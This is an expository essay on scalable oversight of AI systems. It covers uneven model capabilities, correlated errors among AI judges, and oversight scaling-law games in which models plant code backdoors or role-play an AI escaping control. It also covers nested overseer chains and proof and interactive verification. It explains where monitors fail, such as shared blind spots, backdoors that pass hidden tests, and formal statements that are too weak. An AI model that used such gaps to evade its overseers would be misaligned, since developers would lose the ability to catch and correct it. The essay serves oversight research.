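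Changing the weights never changes the order of Models A, B and C, but moving two percentage points of weight from mathematics to counting crossings is enough to put the person ahead of Model C. The average requirement, under which the overseer needs more general ability than the system, therefore works much better between two models than between a person and a model.

Real comparisons show some of the same reversal. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain a token. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened, and scored almost perfectly once they could see the full history. The models had the history from the start, but several still scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers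 added a text description that contained no information beyond what was in the picture. On a pattern-completion test, people did much better with pictures than with symbols, and the models did the opposite.

The researchers then checked whether each model scored low in the same conditions as people did. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as well as one person matches another. For the other eight, the correlation was near zero or negative. The human group had only eleven people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

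Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined "jagged frontier" in 2023 for this mixture of excellent and terrible work that doesn't follow human ideas of difficulty (*The Shape of AI*, One Useful Thing). Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. They subtract the human average from the model's score on each task and divide by the human standard deviation, the typical distance of a person's score from that average. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. A system that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task has an index of zero.

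Morris and colleagues give a worked example with two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of expert humans on a mathematics competition, and 1.02 below the general human average on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. These scores give an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, both above average, and the index dropped to 0.91. It dropped because the new model improved on both tasks but gained more on the weaker one. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to measure how jagged either model is overall.

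*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that could be better for choosing an overseer. It labels test questions by how much they demand of abilities such as memory, spatial understanding and social reasoning, and infers the level at which a system starts to fail. The paper compares this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which predicts her next attempt better than knowing that she has cleared 85% of the bars so far. The six AI systems profiled varied more between abilities than between model families, meaning that models from different companies tended to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

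### Whether the unevenness will last

A person who relies on a system's weak spots to oversee it needs those spots to stay weak. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gives four reasons to expect AI to remain uneven, but allows that it may eventually surpass people at most or all things.

One explanation for this unevenness is that some tasks are easier to check than others. Developers can train a model intensively wherever they have a reliable signal of success, which is why AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and programming. Nobody has such a signal for business strategy, or for planning three children's summer camps. If this is right, it helps overseers, because systems will tend to pull furthest ahead of people in the subjects where people can best check their work.

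Tasks also differ in how much of their context fits into text that a model can read. Toner contrasts code, which fits easily, with the work of a colleague who manages university research grants and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to call for an exception. An engineer reviewing an agent's work may have the same kind of advantage over the agent, since she knows what her company promised a customer last spring even if nobody wrote it down.

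Toner's third reason is that some settings contain adversaries. A scientist's AI assistant works among people who want it to succeed, but an AI customer-service agent meets strangers who may try to trick it, for instance by hiding instructions in text it reads. An AI monitor is in a similar position if the system it watches is trying to mislead it, because much of what it reads was written by that system. Finally, AI lags further behind in physical work than in mental work, and many apparently mental jobs have a physical part. Toner doubts that an AI could match the advice of a senior laboratory scientist who has spent decades tinkering with equipment.

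People who expect the unevenness to fade often argue that AI will soon automate AI research and can then fix its remaining weaknesses. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself to overcome any deficit. Haznitrama and colleagues' results slightly support this view, since the two models whose failures resembled people's were also the strongest.

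One Useful Thing describes Tomas Pueyo's argument that even if AI stays relatively bad at some things, its worst skills could end up better than any person's, because its abilities are growing while human abilities are mostly fixed. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter, replies that some weaknesses may prove stubborn, such as language models' failure to learn permanently from new tasks. But he also expects sudden jumps in ability, because AI companies concentrate on removing a weakness once it holds back many uses.

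Pueyo's scenario is as serious for a human overseer as a smooth profile, because the overseer would no longer be ahead in any skill. The jaggedness index would not distinguish the two, because Morris and colleagues cap each result. With a cap of three standard deviations, for example, a system four standard deviations above people at one task and twenty above them at another would have an index of zero.

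Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles show how quickly a gap can close. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version of the puzzles. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. When ARC Prize released the third version in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, so a good part of the remaining gap lay in the software around the model.

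Performance elsewhere is still much lower. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3% of projects. The best agent managed only 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anyone who bases an oversight plan on something AI can't do should retest that weakness with each new model.

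### Overseers with the same blind spots

If models have their troughs in similar places, a second model may miss exactly what the first one missed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure how alike models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two good models agree often just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. So the researchers built on a measure that counts only the agreement beyond chance:

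κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agree on 91% of questions with two possible answers, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. A κ of zero means they agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. The full version, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA, also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

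They then had nine models judge 39 others' answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of those higher marks were deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges by getting the same questions right. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right to the small Qwen model's 41%.

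Differences between models also helped in training. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models gained more on tasks where they differed more from the weaker ones. The researchers also found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, which is a problem for any plan to solve oversight by waiting for better judges.

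Later studies suggest that switching providers doesn't help much. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers make errors about as correlated as judges from the same provider, and greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, where 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, though the cause is uncertain. The judges may share habits from training, but the people who set the reference marks also disagreed among themselves or followed unwritten conventions.

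Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how much such correlation costs. If two overseers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad items, and their misses correlate at ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two overseers each miss 30% of bad items. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of bad items. If their misses correlate at 0.6, both miss 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or 21.6%. In the correlated case, the second overseer catches only 28% of the bad items the first one missed, although it catches 70% of bad items overall.

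By the same formula, lowering each overseer's own miss rate can help more than making their errors less correlated. Halving the correlation to 0.3 would reduce the joint misses to 15.3%, while leaving it at 0.6 but cutting each overseer's miss rate from 30% to 20% would reduce them to 13.6%. Gorbett and colleagues found that lower correlation had a similarly limited effect when 15 open models, from five families, judged whether prewritten statements were true. In one set of comparisons, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The researchers think errors may correlate more when one model judges another's own writing.

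Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept a statement that one number is smaller than another and a second statement that it is larger, we know both are wrong about one of the statements without comparing the numbers ourselves. But if both accept only the false statement, this check can't distinguish their error from agreement on the truth. On three of the datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and contradictions exposed only 2% to 11%. The check also gets weaker as models become more consistent, because a model that never contradicts itself can still be wrong.

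These results complicate the idea that the best overseer is the most capable one available. If the model that misses 30% of bad items were paired with a person who misses 40%, and their misses were unrelated, the pair would jointly miss only 12%, far less than the two correlated models. She would be a better partner than the second model as long as she missed less than 72%. Few people have misses wholly unrelated to a model's, and Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that a modest reduction in correlation helps little. But the human and AI profiles in Haznitrama and colleagues' tests differ in kind, which gives a person a better chance of being a useful second check than another model of the same sort. She loses that advantage if she relies on the model's summary of its work, because she will then tend to miss whatever the summary leaves out.

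## How oversight success changes with the capability gap

A single rating for general ability may predict how often a weaker model succeeds in overseeing a stronger one, even though it leaves out a lot. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other misbehaves. They used the results to forecast how overseers would do against much stronger systems.

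### Ratings and odds

In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds. If the overseer's rating at a game is G and the system's is H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the overseer is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, of games. At 200 points behind it wins 24%, and at 800 it wins 1%. Only the difference in ratings matters, so adding a thousand points to everyone's rating would change nothing.

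The formula also implies that an overseer can be the better player and still lose often. Engels and colleagues point out that American rules require nuclear reactors to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. To fail only once in 10,000 games, an overseer would have to be about 1,600 points ahead. That figure is a large extrapolation, because checking so low a failure rate would take tens of thousands of games between the same two players.

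Each model has a general rating, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. For each game, the model also has one rating as overseer and another as the misbehaving system, which the researchers chose to match the observed win rates as closely as possible. Two models whose general ratings differ by 400 points can therefore differ by more or less than that in a particular game, or not at all.

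### From general ability to skill at a game

The model of oversight takes a general rating and returns a game rating. Engels and colleagues call the flat stretch at the bottom of the line *task incompetence* and the one at the top *task saturation*. On the sloping part between them,

game rating = b + m × general rating

where the slope m is the number of game points a player gains for each point of general ability, and b sets the height of the line.

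Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by ending successive turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. All three stretches of the line appeared. Among the strongest models, ratings were higher for going first than for going second, as one would expect, because a first player who knows this strategy can't be beaten, however intelligent the opponent.

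The overseer and the system have separate lines. Suppose the overseer's general rating is x and the system is d points ahead. On the sloping parts, the overseer's lead in the game is

lead = (bₒ − bₛ) + (mₒ − mₛ) × x − mₛ × d

with o for overseer and s for system. The last term is the cost of the capability gap, and it depends only on the system's slope. If general ability hardly helps a system to misbehave, then a much smarter system is hardly more dangerous in that game. The middle term shows what happens when both sides improve by the same amount, which is that the side with the steeper slope gains.

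For example, an overseer might face a system whose general rating is 400 points higher than its own, though it would be evenly matched with a system of equal general rating. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the system's is 0.5, the overseer is 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time. If both then gain 400 general points, the general gap stays at 400, but the overseer's win rate rises to 50%. With the slopes swapped, the overseer's win rate starts at 9% and falls to 3% after the same gains.

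A fixed threshold works if the system's line levels off, because an overseer 382 points above the system's highest possible rating in the game wins at least 90% of games, however intelligent the system becomes. But the overseer's line may level off first. If the system's line continues to rise after that, no minimum is high enough, and making the overseer smarter doesn't help. Whether a fixed threshold exists therefore depends on where both ceilings are. The counting game is an easy case because perfect play is so simple. In their forecasts for the four oversight games, the researchers assumed that neither side reaches a ceiling.

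### Four games

In the game Mafia, five villagers play against one secret killer, who eliminates a player each night. Each day the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote someone out. The villagers are the overseers and win by voting out the killer. Both sides played better as general ability rose, but the villagers improved faster.

In Debate, the overseer is the judge. More capable judges did better, whereas more capable debaters were hardly any better at winning.

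Backdoor Code most closely resembles the work of the engineer who reviews a coding agent's change. The system alters a correct program so that it still passes a set of hidden tests but fails on one input the system chooses. The overseer then gives five separate verdicts on whether the code contains a backdoor, and the majority counts. Among the models tested, overseers had higher ratings, but the system's slope was steeper, so a future model could be better at planting backdoors than at finding them.

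That slope is steeper because more capable models produced working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better. The system gets up to five attempts to make a working backdoor and loses automatically if all five fail. Once a backdoor worked, the overseer was just as likely to catch it whether a strong or a weak model had written it. The system's rating in this game therefore partly measures programming ability. If every attempt worked, further gains would have to come from concealment.

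Wargames is a role-play set at a fictional company, OpenMind, that is close to building artificial general intelligence. One model plays an AI trying to escape control, another tries to contain it, and a narrator describes what happens in each simulated month. Here too the overseer's skill rose faster than the system's, although the system's results were scattered more widely around the fitted line.

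### Chains of overseers

If one overseer can't handle a much stronger system, a chain of overseers might. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, people treat the stronger model as trusted and have it oversee the next, until the chain reaches the system they wanted to control. Arbital's approval-directed bootstrapping is an earlier version of this idea.

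Every step must succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success. Adding steps makes each one easier by narrowing its gap, but also adds opportunities to fail. The table applies the formula to a general gap of 800 points, with both slopes equal to 1. In the middle column, the overseer would be 400 points better at the game than a system of equal general ability. In the last column, an overseer and a system of equal general ability would be evenly matched.

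| Steps | Whole chain succeeds, game favours overseer | Whole chain succeeds, even game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

In the favourable game, four steps do much better than one because each has a 76% chance of success. In the even game, the overseer still faces a stronger opponent at each step, so adding steps only multiplies poor odds. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in an even game with these slopes, and in a game that is extremely hard for the overseer. In a game that very strongly favours the overseer, the best number approaches one step for every 174 points of general gap, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500.

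Their calculations also show, counterintuitively, that a larger gap in general ability makes oversight *easier* if the final system's skill at the game stays the same. With the slopes fixed, a system that needs more general intelligence to reach a given level of skill must have weaker predecessors, and the chain can start with those. In this model, then, a system defeats its overseer through skill at the particular game, and general intelligence matters only as a way to acquire that skill.

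For a general gap of 400 points, the predicted success rates are as follows.

| Game | Side whose skill rises faster | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | System | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

For each game, the researchers tried every number of steps from 1 to 20, and these rates use the number with the best odds. A single step was among the options, so one overseer facing the system directly would do no better. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range and one step is best beyond it, because the system's steeper slope eventually gives it the advantage.

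Most of the spread in these rates comes from Debate; the other three are within about four percentage points of each other. A judge who tosses a coin in Debate is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. As the gap grows, the predicted rate therefore settles near 50% in Debate but falls close to zero in the other games by about 1,000 points. So the spread is weaker evidence than it seems that the same gap is much more manageable in some games than in others.

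The slopes are better evidence that the general gap alone doesn't determine whether oversight succeeds. Extra general ability barely helped a debater but considerably helped a model planting backdoors. Someone who knew only that a system was 200 points ahead of its overseer couldn't say whether another 200 would make much difference, because that depends on the overseer's task. For the same reason, Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that overseers start with an advantage and gain more from intelligence than the systems they check. A company may be able to do this even if it can't make its overseer smarter.

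None of the predicted rates would be acceptable for a dangerous system, and the risk grows with repeated runs. If each run of a chain fails with probability p, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after k runs is (1 − p)ᵏ. Even if p were 1%, that chance would drop to about half after 69 runs.

### How far to trust the forecast

The 14 models that the researchers list had general ratings from 1103, for a small Llama model, to 1377, for a version of ChatGPT-4o. The largest gap between any two was 274 points, short of 400, so the predicted rates come from extending straight lines beyond the data. A ceiling just past the tested range could raise or lower those rates. The tests ran between February and April 2025, and the list includes no models trained to reason at length, which may have different slopes.

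The general ratings are also open to doubt, because they record which answers people prefer in conversation, and that is only loosely related to planting or finding a backdoor. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes a review of two million Chatbot Arena contests and 243 models, and reports that companies had gamed the rankings, so high scores may not reflect capability well. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are imperfect but consider them reasonably reliable. Any error in the ratings carries over to the slopes. For instance, if voters reward a fluent style, a general rating partly measures persuasiveness, which an overseer has to resist.

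The researchers produced all the misbehaviour by telling models to deceive, because they couldn't retrain the many models whose developers keep them private. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that they left it out. A model that had learned to deceive through long training might be much better at it than one following instructions, in which case the system's ratings are too low.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, not whole chains, and multiplied the success rates. This is correct only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. They note that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors either worse or milder. Suppose a chain has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chain succeeds 25% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 50% of the time, so correlation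 of this kind helps when every step has to succeed.

Correlation makes it harder to tell whether a step has worked. People will probably want several tests, perhaps run by AI, before they trust the next model, but tests with the same blind spot provide little more evidence than a single test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes this problem in safety research done by AI agents. The agents share weights, and their studies share assumptions and methods, so the uncertainties in their conclusions are correlated and hard to combine into one judgement about safety. A flawed model could pass every test and become the trusted overseer for the rest of the chain.

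*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues as background but takes a different approach to numerical assurance. It combines methods for making agents cautious with *conformal* techniques, which use earlier cases to set a cut-off that keeps errors below a chosen rate. The resulting protocol runs while an agent carries out a series of actions, which is much closer to ordinary use than a game of Mafia.

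More realistic games would also help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper by researchers at UK AISI, proposes several experiments, which Clark (2026) lists in *Import AI 459*. In one, a red team has an AI agent hide errors in a body of research papers, and a blue team tries to find them with the help of AI agents. In another, teams of non-experts attempt a research project that has already been completed, to measure how far they get with the help of agents.

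## Verification: when checking is easier than producing

People who expect weak overseers to manage strong systems usually rely on the idea that checking work takes less skill and time than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any visitor can quickly tell whether it works (though not whether it stores passwords safely). However, checking a sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as doing the sum, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

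Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. Reading a program to check that it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written thorough tests, anyone can run them on any number of candidate programs. The engineer who reviews a coding agent's work depends on such tests, so it matters a lot if the agent loosens one.

### Problems with easily checked answers

The mathematical version of the idea comes from the theory of computation. One example is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of 60 whole numbers add up to exactly a given total. The obvious method is to try every selection, and there are 2⁶⁰ of these, about a billion billion. But if somebody provides a selection that works, anyone can confirm it with at most 59 additions.

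A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a piece of evidence like this, called a certificate, that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

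The definition requires a quick check only when the answer is "yes". If no selection adds up to the total, there may be no quick way to show it. An overseer may likewise have no quick way to confirm that a picture contains no hidden message or that a program has no backdoor.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that NP is a misleading source of intuitions because it includes only problems whose answers are easy to check. It therefore supports only the claim that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. His counterexample is the halting problem. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Any such method would be wrong about a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite, running forever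 if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever".

One reply in the online discussion was that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, an overseer who asks for a program that halts can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for one that obviously halts. The overseer can also demand evidence, such as the completed grid for a partial Sudoku.

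Many websites already use a version of this rule. Deciding whether a stranger's HTML is harmless is difficult, so they accept only a simpler markup language in which users can't write anything dangerous. Users also lose some harmless features, so the rule helps only if it still allows enough useful work.

The sceptics answered that an adversary would look for work that seems fine to the overseer but isn't, so the overseer would never think to send it back. They argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty.

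Those who argue that checking is easier than producing accept that a deliberately hidden flaw is hard to find, because the attacker can concentrate on one spot while the reviewer has to cover everything. But once somebody points out the flaw, it is usually easy to confirm. A reviewer can confirm a security hole, for example, by carrying out the attack. A second AI could therefore search for flaws while a person confirms what it finds, which is also the idea behind debate. One defender of this view looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it.

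In this arrangement, the person needs only enough skill to follow an explanation, and that requirement may stay fixed. But the AI searching the code for flaws has to keep up with the AI hiding them. If the search finds nothing, the person still has no proof that the code is safe.

### Wentworth and Christiano

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano about AI to whether checking is easier than producing. He thinks Christiano regards checking as generally easy, and therefore expects people to be able to delegate alignment research to AI systems. Wentworth expects delegated work to be bad in ways the person who ordered it doesn't notice.

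His evidence comes from the things in his house. He thinks that if he picked one at random, such as the refrigerator or the desk chair, and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for the flaw when he bought the thing, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He expects alignment research done by AI to have the same problem, because the people ordering it don't fully know what they want or what to pay attention to.

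The discussion under the essay adds cases where checking is hard because information is missing. Suppose 100 workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is bad. Even after the product fails, a worker who made one connector may be unable to tell whether it was at fault. Similarly, a reader of a biology paper can look for signs of careless statistics or invented data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show that the result is right. More intelligence would help little in either case, so these examples are reasons to trust checking less, but they don't support the view that the overseer must be smarter.

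One commenter replied that shoppers have only modest resources for each decision and don't need the best possible refrigerator, since buying an imperfect one is still far better than building one. This fairly describes ordinary commerce, and it suggests that the household examples set too high a standard. A refrigerator with an annoying shelf still keeps food cold, which is what its owner cares about most. But the reply applies to AI only if the flaws people miss are just as harmless.

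Others objected that the essay misdescribes Christiano. One said he holds only that checking is typically easier than producing, not that checking is easy, and that he considers it hard to verify whether somebody is good at their job. For example, if a piece of research takes a year to do and a month to check, checking is much easier than producing, but a reviewer with only an afternoon is still likely to get it wrong.

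The same commenter accused Wentworth of moving from "some properties are hard to check" to "the important ones are hard to check". Wentworth replied that his argument requires only one property that people must verify to survive but can't. As examples, he suggested strategic deception and whether a system is building another AI. The commenter answered that deception takes many forms, some of them detectable, and that developers who catch the simple forms learn something about how likely their training is to produce the others. By this point the two disagreed less about checking in general than about how much warning people would get before a failure they couldn't survive.

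### A checker with no talent for mathematics

In mathematics, a checker can be far weaker than the system it checks and still determine whether a proof is correct. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write *formal proofs*, which break an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check mechanically. A small program at Lean's core checks whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and what came before. That program can't suggest a proof or judge which theorems are interesting, and the system that found the proof would beat it at nearly every mathematical skill.

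Until recently, writing a proof in this form took so much expert labour that few people did it. That changed in the summer of 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November, the same job took 30 hours. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages and had never been fully understood by any human. Axiom reported that this work uncovered 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, and the papers' human reviewers had presumably missed them.

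In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company had the proof on October 18 and the Lean version a day later. The model that formalises a proof can also be weaker than the one that found it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise an earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web had previously reported that a more capable internal model found that proof, using about 10,000 agents over 88 hours.

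Specialists have begun to rely on these certificates. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a partial result on quantum parallel repetition, a problem in quantum information theory. When OpenAI's proof of the full result appeared, he wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed it was correct, and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version.

### Does the formal statement mean what people think it means?

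A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement somebody wrote down, but not that the statement is the one they had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Anyone who forgets this convention may prove something true in Lean that is false in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem can also have a condition that nothing satisfies. Lean will accept a proof that every natural number smaller than zero is prime, because no such numbers exist.

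If a mistake of this kind makes the formal statement false, the prover will fail to prove it, and somebody will probably look into why. A mistake that makes the statement easier than the original is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds and nothing seems wrong. A system that searches hard for statements that will pass the checker will tend to find mistakes of the second kind, whether or not it means to deceive anyone.

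The proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, shows how much work can remain for human reviewers. OpenAI's models had proved that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the result before release. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee planned to publish the Lean version first and leave the 1,147-page written argument for later. In a November 3 update in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

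Douglas and colleagues reported on November 25 that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Proving that a theory with certain properties exists doesn't identify it as Yang–Mills theory if another theory has the same properties. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that proof checkers don't test for.

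The committee members needed to know what Yang–Mills theory is and which properties distinguish it. They didn't need to be able to find the proof, and a computer had already checked each step. This is close to a threshold requirement, though the threshold is very high, few people meet it, and it varies with the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2), so a schoolchild could compare the formal version with the original. The Yang–Mills statement rests on layers of definitions that only specialists can judge.

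The number of such specialists limits how many results anyone can vouch for. On October 6 OpenAI released AI-generated work on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the work had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

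Outside mathematics, stating the goal can take most of the effort. In the discussion under his essay, Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app. The customer could in principle use formal methods to prove that the code does what they want and has no security holes. But they would first have to state those requirements in a formal language, which might take as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

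### Checking by asking questions

Most arguments that AI systems give people are not formal proofs. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) sets out conditions under which a person could still safely accept such an argument. It adapts the classical idea of an *interactive proof*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who may ask questions. In the paper's version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person with limited time who sometimes makes mistakes.

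The claim stays fixed throughout. In each round, the person picks something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or the allotted rounds run out first.

If a false claim passes each of ten independent checks with probability 0.3, it passes all of them with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. No single check is very good, and the person never has to be able to produce the argument herself. To allow for human error, Zhang and colleagues let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case every botched check counts as a pass, so the chance that a false claim gets through a round is at most

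1 − c(1 − q)

With q = 0.3 and c = 0.95, this is 0.335. But checking errors can also cause a true claim to be rejected, since it has to pass every round. The table shows both effects, assuming the model always gives an adequate answer when its claim is true.

| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 77% |
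| 10 | 0.002% | 60% |

A person who can tolerate accepting 5% of false claims should therefore stop after three checks. With ten checks, she would accept far fewer false claims, but she could reject up to 40% of true ones.

These figures depend on knowing q, whose value Zhang and colleagues leave to be set for each application. In one of their examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and checks one at random in each round. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, each check has a 1% chance of finding it. The organiser would need 299 random checks to bring the chance of missing the clash below 5%, so it would be better to check each of the 100 requirements once.

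Some answers take far less computation to check than to produce. Suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the result as C. In a test devised by Freivalds, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one Freivalds check takes about three million. Five checks, each with a new random column, reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer to at most about 3%, even if only one entry is wrong.

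Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with a person who multiplies the tables directly, given the same total effort. Direct multiplication would catch every error if done perfectly, but they assume that the person makes a mistake about 6% of the time, which misses their target of accepting at most 5% of false claims. The five small checks accept 3.3%. This comparison depends on assumed levels of mental effort, and direct multiplication would also meet the target if it took half the effort they assume.

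### When the checks share a blind spot

The figure of 6 in a million assumes that passing nine checks makes a false claim no more likely to pass the tenth. Suppose instead that one false claim in ten passes every check, perhaps because all the checks rely on the same mistaken textbook, and that the other nine in ten pass each check with probability 0.22. Each check still passes about 30% of false claims, so testing the checks separately would not reveal the difference. But at least 10% of false claims now pass all ten checks, roughly 17,000 times the original figure. Adding more checks of the same kind would hardly lower that percentage.

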